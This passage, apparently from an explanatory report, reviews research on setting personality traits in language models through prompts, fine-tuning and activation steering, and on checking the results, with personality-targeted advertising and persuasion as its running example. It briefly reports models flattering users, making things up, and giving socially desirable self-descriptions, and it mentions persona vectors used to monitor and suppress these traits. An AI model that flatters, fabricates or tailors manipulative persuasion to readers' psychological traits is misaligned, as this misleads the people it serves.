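Without the last instruction, the model might begin with "As a traditional person, you will love…", and readers would react to that description of them as much as to the watch. But it isn't always clear whether a text is using a trait or mentioning it. The advertisement for open people also calls the watch "a creative extension of your individuality", which comes close to describing the reader. The role doesn't specify what a senior advertising specialist would do differently, and it may push every version towards the same advertising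 clichés.

### Setting the strength of a trait

All these prompts treat a trait as either high or low. One way to set intermediate levels is to add words such as "sometimes" or "very".

Caron and Srivastava tried this with adverbs of frequency. The sentence they placed in front of the questionnaire could be "I am never the life of the party", or the same with "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". They scored the adverbs from −2 to 2 and reversed the sign for statements that describe the low end of a trait:

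expected shift = direction of the statement (+1 or −1) × strength of the adverb (−2 to 2)

BERT's trait scores, which could go up to 40, moved roughly as expected. They fell by 3.4 points on average when the expected shift was −2 and rose by 4.0 when it was +2. GPT-2's scores shifted less evenly, falling by 7.3 points at −2 and rising by only 1.6 at +2. The word "sometimes", which should have changed nothing, lowered GPT-2's scores by 2.1.

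The models may also have handled double negatives poorly, such as "I never don't like to draw attention to myself". Some of the effect may have been copying, because the questionnaire included the statement the model had just read. When Caron and Srivastava removed the model's new answer to that statement, the correlation between expected and observed shifts fell from 0.40 to 0.25 for BERT and from 0.54 to 0.40 for GPT-2.

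Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, built a finer scale out of adjectives. They started from Goldberg's adjective pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative", and expanded them to 104 adjectives that cover all five traits and their narrower facets. Adding "a bit", "very" or "extremely" gives nine levels. For this pair they are:

1. extremely silent
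2. very silent
3. silent
4. a bit silent
5. neither silent nor talkative
6. a bit talkative
7. talkative
8. very talkative
9. extremely talkative

A prompt for a given level applies the same qualifier to each of the trait's adjectives. It also includes one of 50 short self-descriptions, with details such as a favourite holiday, to add some variety.

The researchers then gave the model a 300-item personality questionnaire. They presented each statement separately and recorded the answer on the five-point scale that the model gave the highest probability. With five traits, nine levels and 50 self-descriptions, this produced 2,250 simulated respondents and 675,000 answers for each model.

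For 11 of the 12 models, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score was at least 0.80. Rank correlation measures only whether the scores are in the right order, so a model whose scores rose steadily from 2.9 to 3.1 over the nine levels would have a correlation of 1. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore also compared the median scores at the lowest and highest levels, which can differ by at most 4 points. Only the larger models showed a clear difference between the two.

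GPT-4o's overall grade for setting one trait at a time was "excellent", while GPT-3.5 Turbo's was "poor to neutral". Matz and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for some of their tailored advertisements. Each model received the same grade when the prompt set all five traits at once, each to its highest or lowest level (32 combinations). The newest models in the study are GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. The study's peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in 2025.

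Filling in a questionnaire is easier than writing in character. A model prompted with "extremely talkative" can agree with a statement about talking a lot and still write a flat advertisement. Serapio-García and colleagues also had four models, including GPT-4o, write social media posts under the same kind of prompts, and graded all four as excellent. In both tests, the prompts set the personality of the speaker, not the reader, so the results don't show whether a model can write nine different advertisements for readers at nine levels of a trait.

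The levels also don't correspond to positions in a population. A participant at the 15th percentile for conscientiousness might be "disorganized" or "very disorganized", and the scale doesn't specify which. To match levels to percentiles, a developer would have to generate text at each level and have people rate it.

Work from 2025 also favours graded prompts. In *SAC*, Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) used a 16-factor model of personality instead of a five-factor one and described a trait's strength in several ways, including how often it shows and how much effort the person puts into it. Treating strength as a continuous scale gave more consistent and controllable results than switching traits on and off. Studies of persuasive text have been slower to adopt such scales. *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), which examined the language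 that models use for readers with different traits, lists its few intensity levels and lack of trait combinations among its limitations.

Raising one trait can change others. In the experiments by Serapio-García and colleagues, the traits that the prompt did not target stayed fairly stable, although conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted somewhat. Chittem and colleagues found that closely related traits shifted systematically, in directions that make psychological sense. This is realistic, since traits are correlated in people too, but it makes it harder for an experimenter to vary extraversion alone. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, found that changing a model's Big Five traits also affected its results on tests of ability and safety.

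## Setting personality through training and changes to a model's internal activity

A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned about words like "talkative". Developers with access to the model itself can also train it on text with personality labels, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Or they can alter the model's intermediate calculations while it writes, without changing the weights. Almost all of this research concerns the speaker's personality rather than the reader's.

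### Training on text with trait labels

A training example combines a situation, a trait label and a reply. In this invented example, a colleague has just announced an office party:

| Label | Reply |
|---|---|
| High extraversion | Finally! I'm bringing the speakers, and everyone is dancing. |
| Low extraversion | Thanks for letting me know. I might look in for half an hour. |

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training program gives the model the situation and a label, then adjusts the weights to make the matching reply more probable. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

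loss = −ln p(word 1 | situation, label) − ln p(word 2 | word 1, situation, label) − …

If the model gives "Finally" a probability of 1 per cent, that word adds 4.6 to the loss, compared with 1.6 at 20 per cent. After thousands of examples, the label alone shifts the model's word choices.

Preference training uses both replies at once. Under the label "high extraversion", the first reply is the preferred one and the second is the rejected one, and under "low extraversion" they swap. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), increases

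margin = ln[p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)] − ln[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)]

where p₀ is the probability before training and p is the current one. Doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the rejected one gives a margin of 1.39. But the margin also grows if both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The model can therefore drift away from the very text it was meant to learn.

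Researchers used trait labels to control text generation before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. In *Controlling Personality-Based Stylistic Variation with Neural Natural Language Generators* (2018), Oraby, Reed and colleagues used Mairesse and Walker's program PERSONAGE to write 88,855 restaurant descriptions in five personalities, such as extravert and disagreeable. They then trained three small neural networks on these descriptions. All three received the facts about the restaurant. The second also received a token naming the personality, and the third received 36 style settings instead of the token, such as whether to use exclamation marks.

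The network with no personality input made few factual errors but lost most of the variation in style. Adding the token restored the personality but made the network omit more facts. Its disagreeable descriptions left out an average of 0.87 facts each, compared with 0.14 for the network with 36 settings. Even with that network, crowd workers recognised the intended personality in only 17 per cent of the texts meant to sound unconscientious, compared with 80 per cent of the extraverted ones.

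### BIG5-CHAT

Today's models need examples of how people with different personalities write. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their writers' Big Five scores. They divided the scores for each trait into "high" and "low" and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, for each of the five traits.

These "experts" had learned to write posts, not conversations. The researchers therefore took 10,000 social situations from SODA, a collection of dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They kept one speaker's line and generated new replies from the other speaker. At each word, they added together the scores that two models gave to every candidate:

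combined score = base model's score + γ × expert's score

Suppose the base model scores "thanks" at 3 and "whatever" at 2, while the expert, set to low agreeableness, scores them at 0 and 2. If γ, the weight on the expert's scores, is 1, "thanks" totals 3 and "whatever" totals 4, so "whatever" becomes more likely. The base model keeps the conversation coherent, and a higher γ gives the expert more influence over word choice. Generating one reply high in the trait and one low in it for each combination of trait and situation produced 100,000 short dialogues.

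In one training example, Sharif has helped a friend out of a difficult spot and asks how she is. The highly extraverted version of the friend wants to celebrate with a drink, the introverted version would rather go back to her room and rest, and the disagreeable version starts her reply with "Save it, Sharif." A model trained on these replies learns what people with each trait supposedly want, as well as how they talk.

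Li and colleagues describe the data as grounded in human writing, but the connection is indirect because models wrote both sides of every dialogue. The personality labels on the Facebook posts may also be unreliable. A classifier distinguished high from low trait scores in new posts 93.8 per cent of the time. That is surprisingly accurate, since models that infer questionnaire scores from years of posts achieve correlations of only 0.2 to 0.3. One possible explanation is that a program assigned the labels based on the posts' wording, in which case models trained on the dataset would learn to express personality as that program measures it.

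The researchers trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the dialogues, then gave them two personality questionnaires, the 44-item BFI and the 120-item IPIP-NEO. The table shows each model's average score across the five traits, on a scale of 1 to 5, when it was set to the high and low levels.

| Model and questionnaire | Prompt (high / low) | SFT (high / low) | DPO (high / low) |
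|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BFI | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, IPIP-NEO | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, BFI | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, IPIP-NEO | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training outperforms prompting. With the larger model, though, training has an advantage of only 0.2 to 0.3 points, and only for low trait levels, because a simple instruction already produces the maximum score for high levels. Training also seems to produce more realistic combinations of traits, since the correlations between traits were closer to those in people after SFT.

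The effects on reasoning were larger. The original 70B model averaged 54.5 across tests of social reasoning, mathematics, common sense, factual accuracy and general knowledge. After SFT it averaged about 60 with either high or low trait levels, compared with about 50 for prompting. DPO gave 48.3 at high levels and 53.4 at low ones. The gain from SFT came largely from common-sense questions, where scores rose from 53.7 to almost 80. Training on 100,000 short excerpts of casual conversation is unlikely to teach a model that much common sense, so it may mostly have helped the model answer in the expected format.

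Scores also depended on which trait the model expressed. After SFT, the model scored 60.9 with high conscientiousness and 56.9 with low, and 58.7 with high neuroticism and 61.2 with low. DPO made some of these gaps much larger. In mathematics, the model scored 22.1 with high neuroticism and 62.5 with low. Prompting also produced a large gap, 29.1 against 61.8, so training alone does not explain it. An advertiser who wants an anxious voice should probably use a different model for calculations such as discounts.

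### How a steering vector works

Each layer of a language model represents each word of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Later layers transform these numbers, and the last one produces a score for every possible next word. In activation steering, developers add a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the activations at one or more layers.

They first run the model on text high in a trait and on text low in it, and record the activations. The simplest steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

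v = average activation for high-trait text − average activation for low-trait text

During generation, they replace the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait, a negative α weakens it, and zero leaves the model as it was.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose two extraverted texts have activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average (3, 2). Two introverted texts have (0, 3) and (2, 3), which average (1, 3). The steering vector is

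v = (3, 2) − (1, 3) = (2, −1)

The model has now written "On Saturday I'm going to the", and its activation is h = (1, 4). Imagine that only three words can follow, and that the model computes their scores from the two activations x and y:

- library: y
- party: x + 0.5y
- woohoo: x − y

Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total gives the probabilities.

| α | h′ | library | party | woohoo |
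|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 4) | 73% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 1 | (3, 3) | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| 2 | (5, 2) | 2% | 94% | 5% |
| 6 | (13, −2) | 0% | 5% | 95% |

With α = 1, the model probably writes that the speaker goes to a party, but with α = 6 it writes that they go "to the woohoo". Each increase in α raises the score of "woohoo" more than that of any other word, so it eventually becomes the most likely choice, however badly it fits the sentence. Because v is added again at the next word, the text may continue "woohoo woohoo woohoo". In a real model, the later layers complicate this arithmetic, but the outcome is similar. Beyond some value of α, the added vector outweighs the information that keeps the sentence coherent.

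### The study of 406 fictional characters

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, wanted directions that reflect degrees of a trait and not just its two ends. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, from Hamlet to Tony Soprano, and explain every answer. This gave each character five scores and a description. (The model had Tony Soprano disagree that he feels little concern for others.)

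The researchers then put each description in the prompt, asked the model ten general questions and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer, they used linear regression to find the weights w that best predicted the characters' scores:

trait score ≈ w · a + b

Here a is the activation, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The product w · a multiplies each number in a by its weight and adds up the results. The list w then served as the steering vector. It worked well for measurement, and it also separated trait adjectives that were not used in the regression, such as those for high and low extraversion.

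To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and had it pick the five that suited it best. As the steering strength α rose, the choices switched from introverted to extraverted in steps. The output turned to gibberish when α was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect, and the model chose extraverted statements at every α. On open-ended tasks, such as answering a dissatisfied customer, the researchers saw little change in the text. They judged this by reading the answers, so they may have missed a subtle effect.

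Their method may also have steered the model unusually weakly, because they added the vector only at the last word of the prompt, whereas most other studies add it at every word the model writes. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) compared adding a vector at every generated word, every second word, and so on, and found that more frequent additions steered more strongly.

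### Persona vectors and later Big Five steering

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic automated the search for directions and called the results persona vectors. They studied undesirable traits such as flattery and making things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Developers can use the vectors to monitor a model's character or, with a negative α, to suppress traits picked up in fine-tuning.

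*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to the Big Five. A language model takes a description of a trait and writes five pairs of opposite instructions, 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring guide. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the difference between its average activations under the two kinds is the trait's vector. The other questions serve as a test.

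Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model from 2024, one for each end of each trait. GPT-4.1 mini rated how strongly the steered answers expressed the trait, from 0 to 100:

| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23 | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Solitary | 9 | 31 | 46 | 62 |
| Nervous | 7 | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Dependable | 69 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
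| Self-interested | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

Steering can make this model sound very outgoing or very nervous. It cannot make the model much more dependable, because the model already scores near the top of that scale, and it hardly makes the model selfish. Feng and colleagues attribute the resistance to safety training. Equal increases in α don't produce equal changes in personality. The first step towards "nervous" adds 33 points and the second adds 51.

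*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found a similar pattern across 53 traits in two open models. Steering was best at bringing out exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole and impoliteness. It added almost nothing to behaviors the models had already learned in training, such as being respectful.

In a study by Feng and colleagues, a steered Llama 3 8B scored an average of 9.60 out of 10 on PersonalityBench, a set of situational questions. Fine-tuning scored 9.61, a prompt containing a detailed trait description 9.43, and a prompt with a single adjective 8.39. The study also reports that steering preserved general knowledge, but its system chose the steering strength α for each question and picked values near zero on the knowledge test. This shows that the system can reduce steering when it isn't needed, but not that a strongly steered model keeps its knowledge.

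Blas and colleagues tested steering more broadly, on 14 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from 2025. They increased the steering strength, α, step by step until the text stopped being fluent, then compared the best setting with a detailed personality prompt on open-ended questions, with GPT-5.1 rating the answers. Steering scored higher than prompting in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6 to 16.4 per cent. It failed entirely on Gemma 3 1B and scored clearly lower than prompting on Gemma 3 27B (7.5 against 9.0 on a ten-point scale).

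The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the researchers appear to have tuned α on the same questions, while the prompt was standard. The answers were also only about 50 words long, so the comparison would not show any damage that builds up over longer text.

Using the prompt and the vector together worked best in 13 of the 14 models. This fits the result for fictional characters, whose descriptions overrode the vector. A vector that pushes against the prompt may have no effect, while one that pushes in the same direction can make the trait stronger than the prompt alone can.

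The vector's effect also depends heavily on the text used to build it. Blas and colleagues built one kind of vector from the model's activations as it made first-person statements such as "I like to see the best in others", and another from its activations as it answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether such statements described it. They subtracted averages in both cases. Among the six kinds of vector in the study, the one built from the statements had the strongest effect on open-ended answers 89.5 per cent of the time, and the one built from "Yes" and "No" answers did so 1.2 per cent of the time.

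### Traits that move together

A steering vector for one trait usually overlaps with the vectors for others. Cosine similarity measures this overlap, and is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the vector for extraversion is E = (1, 0) and the one for agreeableness is A = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Adding 2E therefore also moves the model 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units towards agreeableness.

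Developers can remove the overlap by subtracting the shared part:

E′ = E − 0.6A = (0.64, −0.48)

This new direction is at right angles to A, so moving along it doesn't change agreeableness. But each unit of α now moves the model only 0.64 units towards extraversion, because the text's friendliness was part of what made it sound extraverted.

Researchers disagree about how much trait directions overlap in practice. Frising and Balcells found them nearly at right angles, and Feng and colleagues described theirs as approximately perpendicular, although their "nervous" and "careless" vectors point partly the same way. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) built their vectors from BIG5-CHAT and concluded that the traits occupy a shared space with fewer dimensions. Differences in the training texts may explain part of the disagreement. If anxious people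 in a dataset also tend to be rude, a vector computed by subtracting averages will capture both traits.

Directions at right angles would not guarantee independent traits in the finished text, since later layers can mix them again. Blas and colleagues measured traits in the text and found that steering one also moved the others. The average strength of the correlation ranged from 0.4 in Qwen3-8B to 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. They left out trends that were far from a straight line, which raises these figures, and a correlation shows how steadily a trait moves, not how far. The way traits correlate in people does not fully explain these side effects, since none of the models reproduced the full pattern that psychologists expect.

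Steering several traits at once causes further problems. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, tried to make Llama 3 8B extraverted, disagreeable and neurotic. When they simply applied three separately trained vectors, the text became incoherent before the personality changed much. Each vector came from the activations of an unsteered model, so once the first vector had shifted the activations, the next no longer matched them.

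To address this, they trained the vectors in sequence, each on a mixture of normal activations and activations already shifted by the earlier vectors. This brought the model close to the target profile. They also capped α for each trait at the point where perplexity, a standard measure of how hard text is to predict, rose by 50 per cent. The model wrote at most 20 tokens per answer, about one sentence, so it is unknown whether the combined personality would last through a whole advertisement.

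Correcting the geometry of steering vectors cannot separate traits that always appear together in the texts used to build them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) used such a correction to try to separate warmth from sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), but its texts contained hardly any examples that were warm without being sycophantic. A developer who wants a sales model to be warm but not sycophantic may first have to write such examples.

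### Choosing between prompting, training and steering

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest comparison of the methods. Its most detailed results are for emotions expressed by Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt with examples conveyed the intended emotion in 87 per cent of open-ended texts, with fluency of 4.6 out of 5. Adding vectors at every layer reached 92 per cent, but fluency fell to 2.4. Adding them at only two middle layers raised fluency to 4.3 but lowered success to 75 per cent. SFT reached 74 per cent with fluency of 4.8, and DPO had the lowest success rate, at 58 per cent.

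The gap between prompting and steering was smaller for personality. For extraversion, steering vectors applied to a narrow band of layers matched or beat the best prompt on situational questions and writing style. The trained models did well on a questionnaire but worse on those two measures, which is a reason to be cautious about the BIG5-CHAT scores.

| | Prompting | Training | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
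| Strength | High, even with a short instruction | High on questionnaires, weaker in open-ended text; DPO is erratic | Can exceed prompting after careful tuning, but fails for some models and traits |
| Graded control | Coarse | Possible by varying the amount of training | Fine, by changing α |
| Cost | Almost none to set up | Labelled data and a training run | Contrasting texts and a search for the right layer and α; little per text |
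| Loss of text quality | Slight | Slight with SFT, larger with DPO | Small up to a limit, then severe |
| Movement in other traits | Some, mainly in related traits | Correlations fairly close to those in people after SFT | Often substantial; combined vectors can ruin the text |

Steering makes the most sense when the exact degree of a trait matters, such as in an experiment that needs five evenly spaced levels of extraversion. Blas and colleagues found that the targeted trait changed almost linearly with α in most cases. A prompt makes more sense for a single extraverted advertisement.

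Steering is often not an option because it requires access to a model's activations, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to customers of their leading models. The steering experiments described here all used open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

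## Checking whether the text carries the intended trait

After prompting, training or steering a model towards extraversion, a developer still has to check whether its text sounds extraverted. Researchers mainly count certain kinds of words, run the text through a trained classifier, ask people to judge it, or give the model a personality questionnaire instead of examining the text. Persuasion experiments need such a check too, because if the message never carried the trait, a failure to persuade provides little evidence about whether matching works. Simchon and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both validated their advertisements.

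### Counting words

The usual program for counting is LIWC, short for Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count. It contains word lists for categories such as anxiety and achievement, and calculates

category score = 100 × words in the category / all words in the text

Counting words from a list takes little computing power, gives the same result every time, and lets a researcher trace a score back to particular words. But it mostly ignores how the words are used. If the anxiety list contains "worried" and "scare", the nine-word sentence "I'm not worried, and nothing here should scare you" scores 22 per cent for anxiety. A text can also sound extraverted without using any of the listed words, as in "Doors at eight. Bring everyone you know."

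Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues applied LIWC to 19 models for *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*. The models came from five companies and ranged from the tiny Qwen 1.5 0.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results describe models from 2024 and earlier. Each prompt asked for a message that would change a particular reader's mind. With its blanks filled in, and paraphrased, one prompt reads:

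> The person you are talking to is a woman who is high in neuroticism. Asked whether abortion should be legal, she answers "no". Change her mind with emotional arguments.

The template has blanks for gender (two options), trait (five), level (low, medium or high), question (five), the reader's current answer (yes or no) and type of argument (emotional or rational). A seventh blank only makes the pronoun agree. Multiplying the options gives 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 600 prompts for each model. The other four questions were about the death penalty, gay marriage, illegal immigration and climate change.

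The models completed 9,171 of the 11,400 tasks, or 80 per cent. Anthropic's and Meta's models and one of Alibaba's often refused, while most of the others usually complied. The researchers counted a response as complete if it contained arguments, even if the model had first refused, and did not assess how good the arguments were. They left refusals out of the word counts, which could distort comparisons between models if some refused mainly on certain topics.

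The researchers chose 13 word categories that earlier studies had linked to persuading people with particular traits. Two categories were each linked to two traits, making 15 pairs of category and trait. For each pair, they tested whether the trait in the prompt was the most important influence on how often each model used the category. If it was for at least 30 per cent of the models, they compared messages for readers high and low in the trait.

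| Reader's trait | Categories expected to change | Change from low to high level (models with a significant change) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Anxiety, negative emotion, anger, sadness | Anxiety +0.41 (9), negative emotion +0.56 (6) |
| Conscientiousness | Achievement, drives, analytical thinking | Achievement +0.44 (5) |
| Openness | Cognitive processes, uniqueness, analytical thinking, achievement | Cognitive processes −1.76 (2), uniqueness −0.013 (1) |
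| Extraversion | Social behaviour, references to people | None |
| Agreeableness | Positive emotion, interpersonal conflict | None |

These changes are small. An increase of 0.41 percentage points is about one extra anxiety word per 250 words. The averages cover only the models with a statistically significant change, so they overstate the change in a typical model. If the researchers ran the comparison on all 19 models, chance would produce about one significant result per category. Nine models using more anxiety words is therefore good evidence of a real change, but the results for openness could easily be noise. The openness results are also contrary to expectation, since words like "think" and "know" were supposed to appeal to open readers. No model made more than seven of the 15 expected adjustments.

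The study measured the wording of its 9,171 messages but did not test whether they persuaded readers. Its description of Alibaba's models as good at persuading conscientious people is based only on the models' use of more of the expected words. An extra sentence about disaster might persuade an anxious reader or make them stop reading.

The study's examples show that a word count can be a poor measure of the impression a text makes. The example with the highest anger score is a calm numbered list by GPT-4 Turbo that recommends "expressing empathy". It discusses murder and execution, which probably explains the score. The example with the most anxiety words, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, opens by explaining how to appeal to "a highly neurotic male", so it would hardly work as a message to him.

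### Classifiers and model judges

A trained classifier learns from texts whose writers have known trait scores, and it can use word combinations that no word list contains. But it will learn anything that separates high scorers from low scorers. If the people high in openness in its training data often wrote about art, it may label a dull paragraph about gallery opening hours as high in openness. PsyPost's *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* describes research that therefore tested whether such systems rely on cues that fit personality theory, as well as how often they are right.

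A classifier trained on human writing may also work less well on generated text. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), researchers found it harder to infer people's traits from their writing after a language model had edited it. If developers train the generator and the classifier on the same labelled posts, the classifier will instead overrate the generated text, because it will count any pattern the generator learned from those posts as a sign of the trait, including patterns unrelated to personality.

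Many recent studies use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* to find out how a trait instruction interacts with the rest of the prompt. They had GPT-5.2 play a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer. In the prompt, they described the character as high in one of the five traits or left personality out, and asked for an emotional style, a rational style or neither. They described an extraverted character, for instance, as "active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative". They generated 20 dialogues for each of the 54 combinations in both English and Japanese, for a total of 1,080 in each language.

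Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the character's traits from 1 to 5. The table shows how much of the variation in the English ratings each part of the prompt accounts for. Combinations of these parts and random differences between dialogues account for the rest.

| Rated trait | Trait instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
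| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

The style instruction affected how conscientious characters seemed far more than the trait instruction did. Characters tended to seem more conscientious when the prompt asked for a rational style and more agreeable when it asked for an emotional one.

The salesperson role reduced the differences between personalities. With no trait in the prompt, the salesperson seemed more conscientious and less open than the chat partner. When the prompt named a trait, the salespeople's overall profiles were still similar, except for the neurotic one's. A competent salesperson is already organised, friendly and fairly talkative, so the trait instruction may change little. But the customer also seemed more conscientious and less open, so the cause may be the microwave-buying task rather than the salesperson role.

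Prompts for advertising text often assign the model a role, such as the senior advertising specialist in the prompts by Xu and colleagues. A trait that shows clearly in casual chat may be much fainter in such a text. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch found that identical personality prompts led to different language and behaviour in ice-breaking, negotiation, group decisions and empathy tasks. Developers therefore need to test the prompt on the task they will use it for.

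Nagao and colleagues used no human raters. They had a second model, o3-mini, rate the English dialogues again, and its ratings correlated with the first model's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. As with the Facebook ratings that Marengo and colleagues collected, even close agreement would be weak evidence that the text carries the intended trait, because two models can share the same stereotype of a neurotic person.

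### Human judges

The most direct way to check text written for people is to ask people what personality it conveys. Human judges notice irony and unconvincing wording that word counts miss. But they are slow, expensive and usually few (PERSONAGE had two or three), and their general impression of the text can affect their ratings of every trait.

A study by Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff, published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026, compared human and machine judges on the same texts. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, the researchers gave seven models and 70 people personality questionnaires and open-ended questions in German about their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. They questioned each model ten times to get 70 self-descriptions by models, alongside the 70 by people. Ten people and six chatbots then rated each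 writer's traits. Most of the models were from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and the newest was Gemini 2.5.

The models' questionnaire answers were fairly stable from one time to the next and indicated more conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability than the people's answers did. Human raters who read the texts also scored the models higher than the human authors on every trait examined, especially emotional stability. Chatbot raters scored the human authors higher than the human raters did on some traits, including openness and self-esteem, so chatbot and human scores are not interchangeable.

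The raters also guessed whether a person or a model had written each text. The human raters were right 83 per cent of the time and the chatbots 67 per cent, although the best two chatbots, Gemma and Gemini, did about as well as the average person. The human raters said they recognised the models' texts by their length and stilted, technical language. Those features may also have affected their personality ratings, since a long, orderly answer about coping with stress can seem emotionally stable whatever the prompt asked for.

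In the study Mainz University describes, models answered with no assigned trait, so it doesn't test whether a prompt for introversion works. But it shows why a check needs a comparison text from the same model. If judges rate an "agreeable" message 4.5 out of 5, that is weak evidence that the prompt worked if the model's ordinary message would have scored 4.4.

### Giving the questionnaire to the model

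Developers can give a model a 300-item questionnaire in minutes, without generating or rating any text. Researchers in this field disagree most about whether the model's answers mean anything.

The main defence comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who gave two Big Five questionnaires to 18 models. They repeated each one 1,250 times with different self-descriptions and instructions in the prompt. They accepted a model's scores as valid only if these passed several tests:

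- Answers to items about the same trait had to be consistent.
- The two questionnaires had to agree on each trait, and agree clearly less across different traits.
- The scores had to relate to 11 other psychological tests as they do in people.

Some models, mostly larger ones with instruction training, passed under some prompts. This standard is demanding, but the 11 other tests also relied on answers from the same model. The social media posts the researchers generated are therefore better evidence that a prompted trait carries over into writing.

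Critics object first that the answers are unstable. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites work by Tosato and colleagues in which scores changed when the items were paraphrased or reordered, or when the preceding conversation differed. However, the review *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* calls reproducible differences between models the most robust finding in the literature. Both can be true, because models often repeat their answers when the questions are presented the same way but may answer differently when the presentation changes.

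Models also tend to give flattering answers about themselves. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports this tendency in GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM-2, and says it is stronger in newer and larger models. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04. A prompt for high conscientiousness could therefore raise GPT-5's score by at most 0.31 points, so its effect would barely show on the questionnaire.

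The strongest attack on the scores so far comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They separated a model's apparent trait from response bias, its tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the statement. Let F be its average answer to statements describing the high end of a trait and R its average answer to those describing the low end. On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3,

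trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

Suppose a model answers 4 to everything, agreeing both that it is talkative and that it is quiet. Its trait score is 3, the midpoint, and its bias is 1. A questionnaire with only "talkative" statements would give it an extraversion score of 4, while one with only "quiet" statements would give it a 2, because answers to those statements are reversed in scoring.

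Among 20,993 people, F and R were negatively correlated for every trait, between −0.69 and −0.82, as they should be if talkative people deny being quiet. Among 56 models the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. The share of the differences that comes from bias is

bias share = (1 + correlation)/2

which gives 81 to 90 per cent for models and 9 to 16 per cent for people. Five of the open models gave the same number for all 300 statements. Commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, were less biased than open ones but still more so than the average person. Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96, and this consistency disappeared when half of the items were reversed.

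These results concern differences between models in their default state. If companies train their assistants to have similar characters, the models will differ little, and most of the differences in their questionnaire scores will come from bias. Bias is a much harder explanation to defend when a prompt moves a single model's score from 1.4 to 4.9, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, if the questionnaire is balanced. Meyer and colleagues therefore give a strong reason to distrust claims that one model is more agreeable than another, but a weaker reason to distrust a before-and-after test of a prompt.

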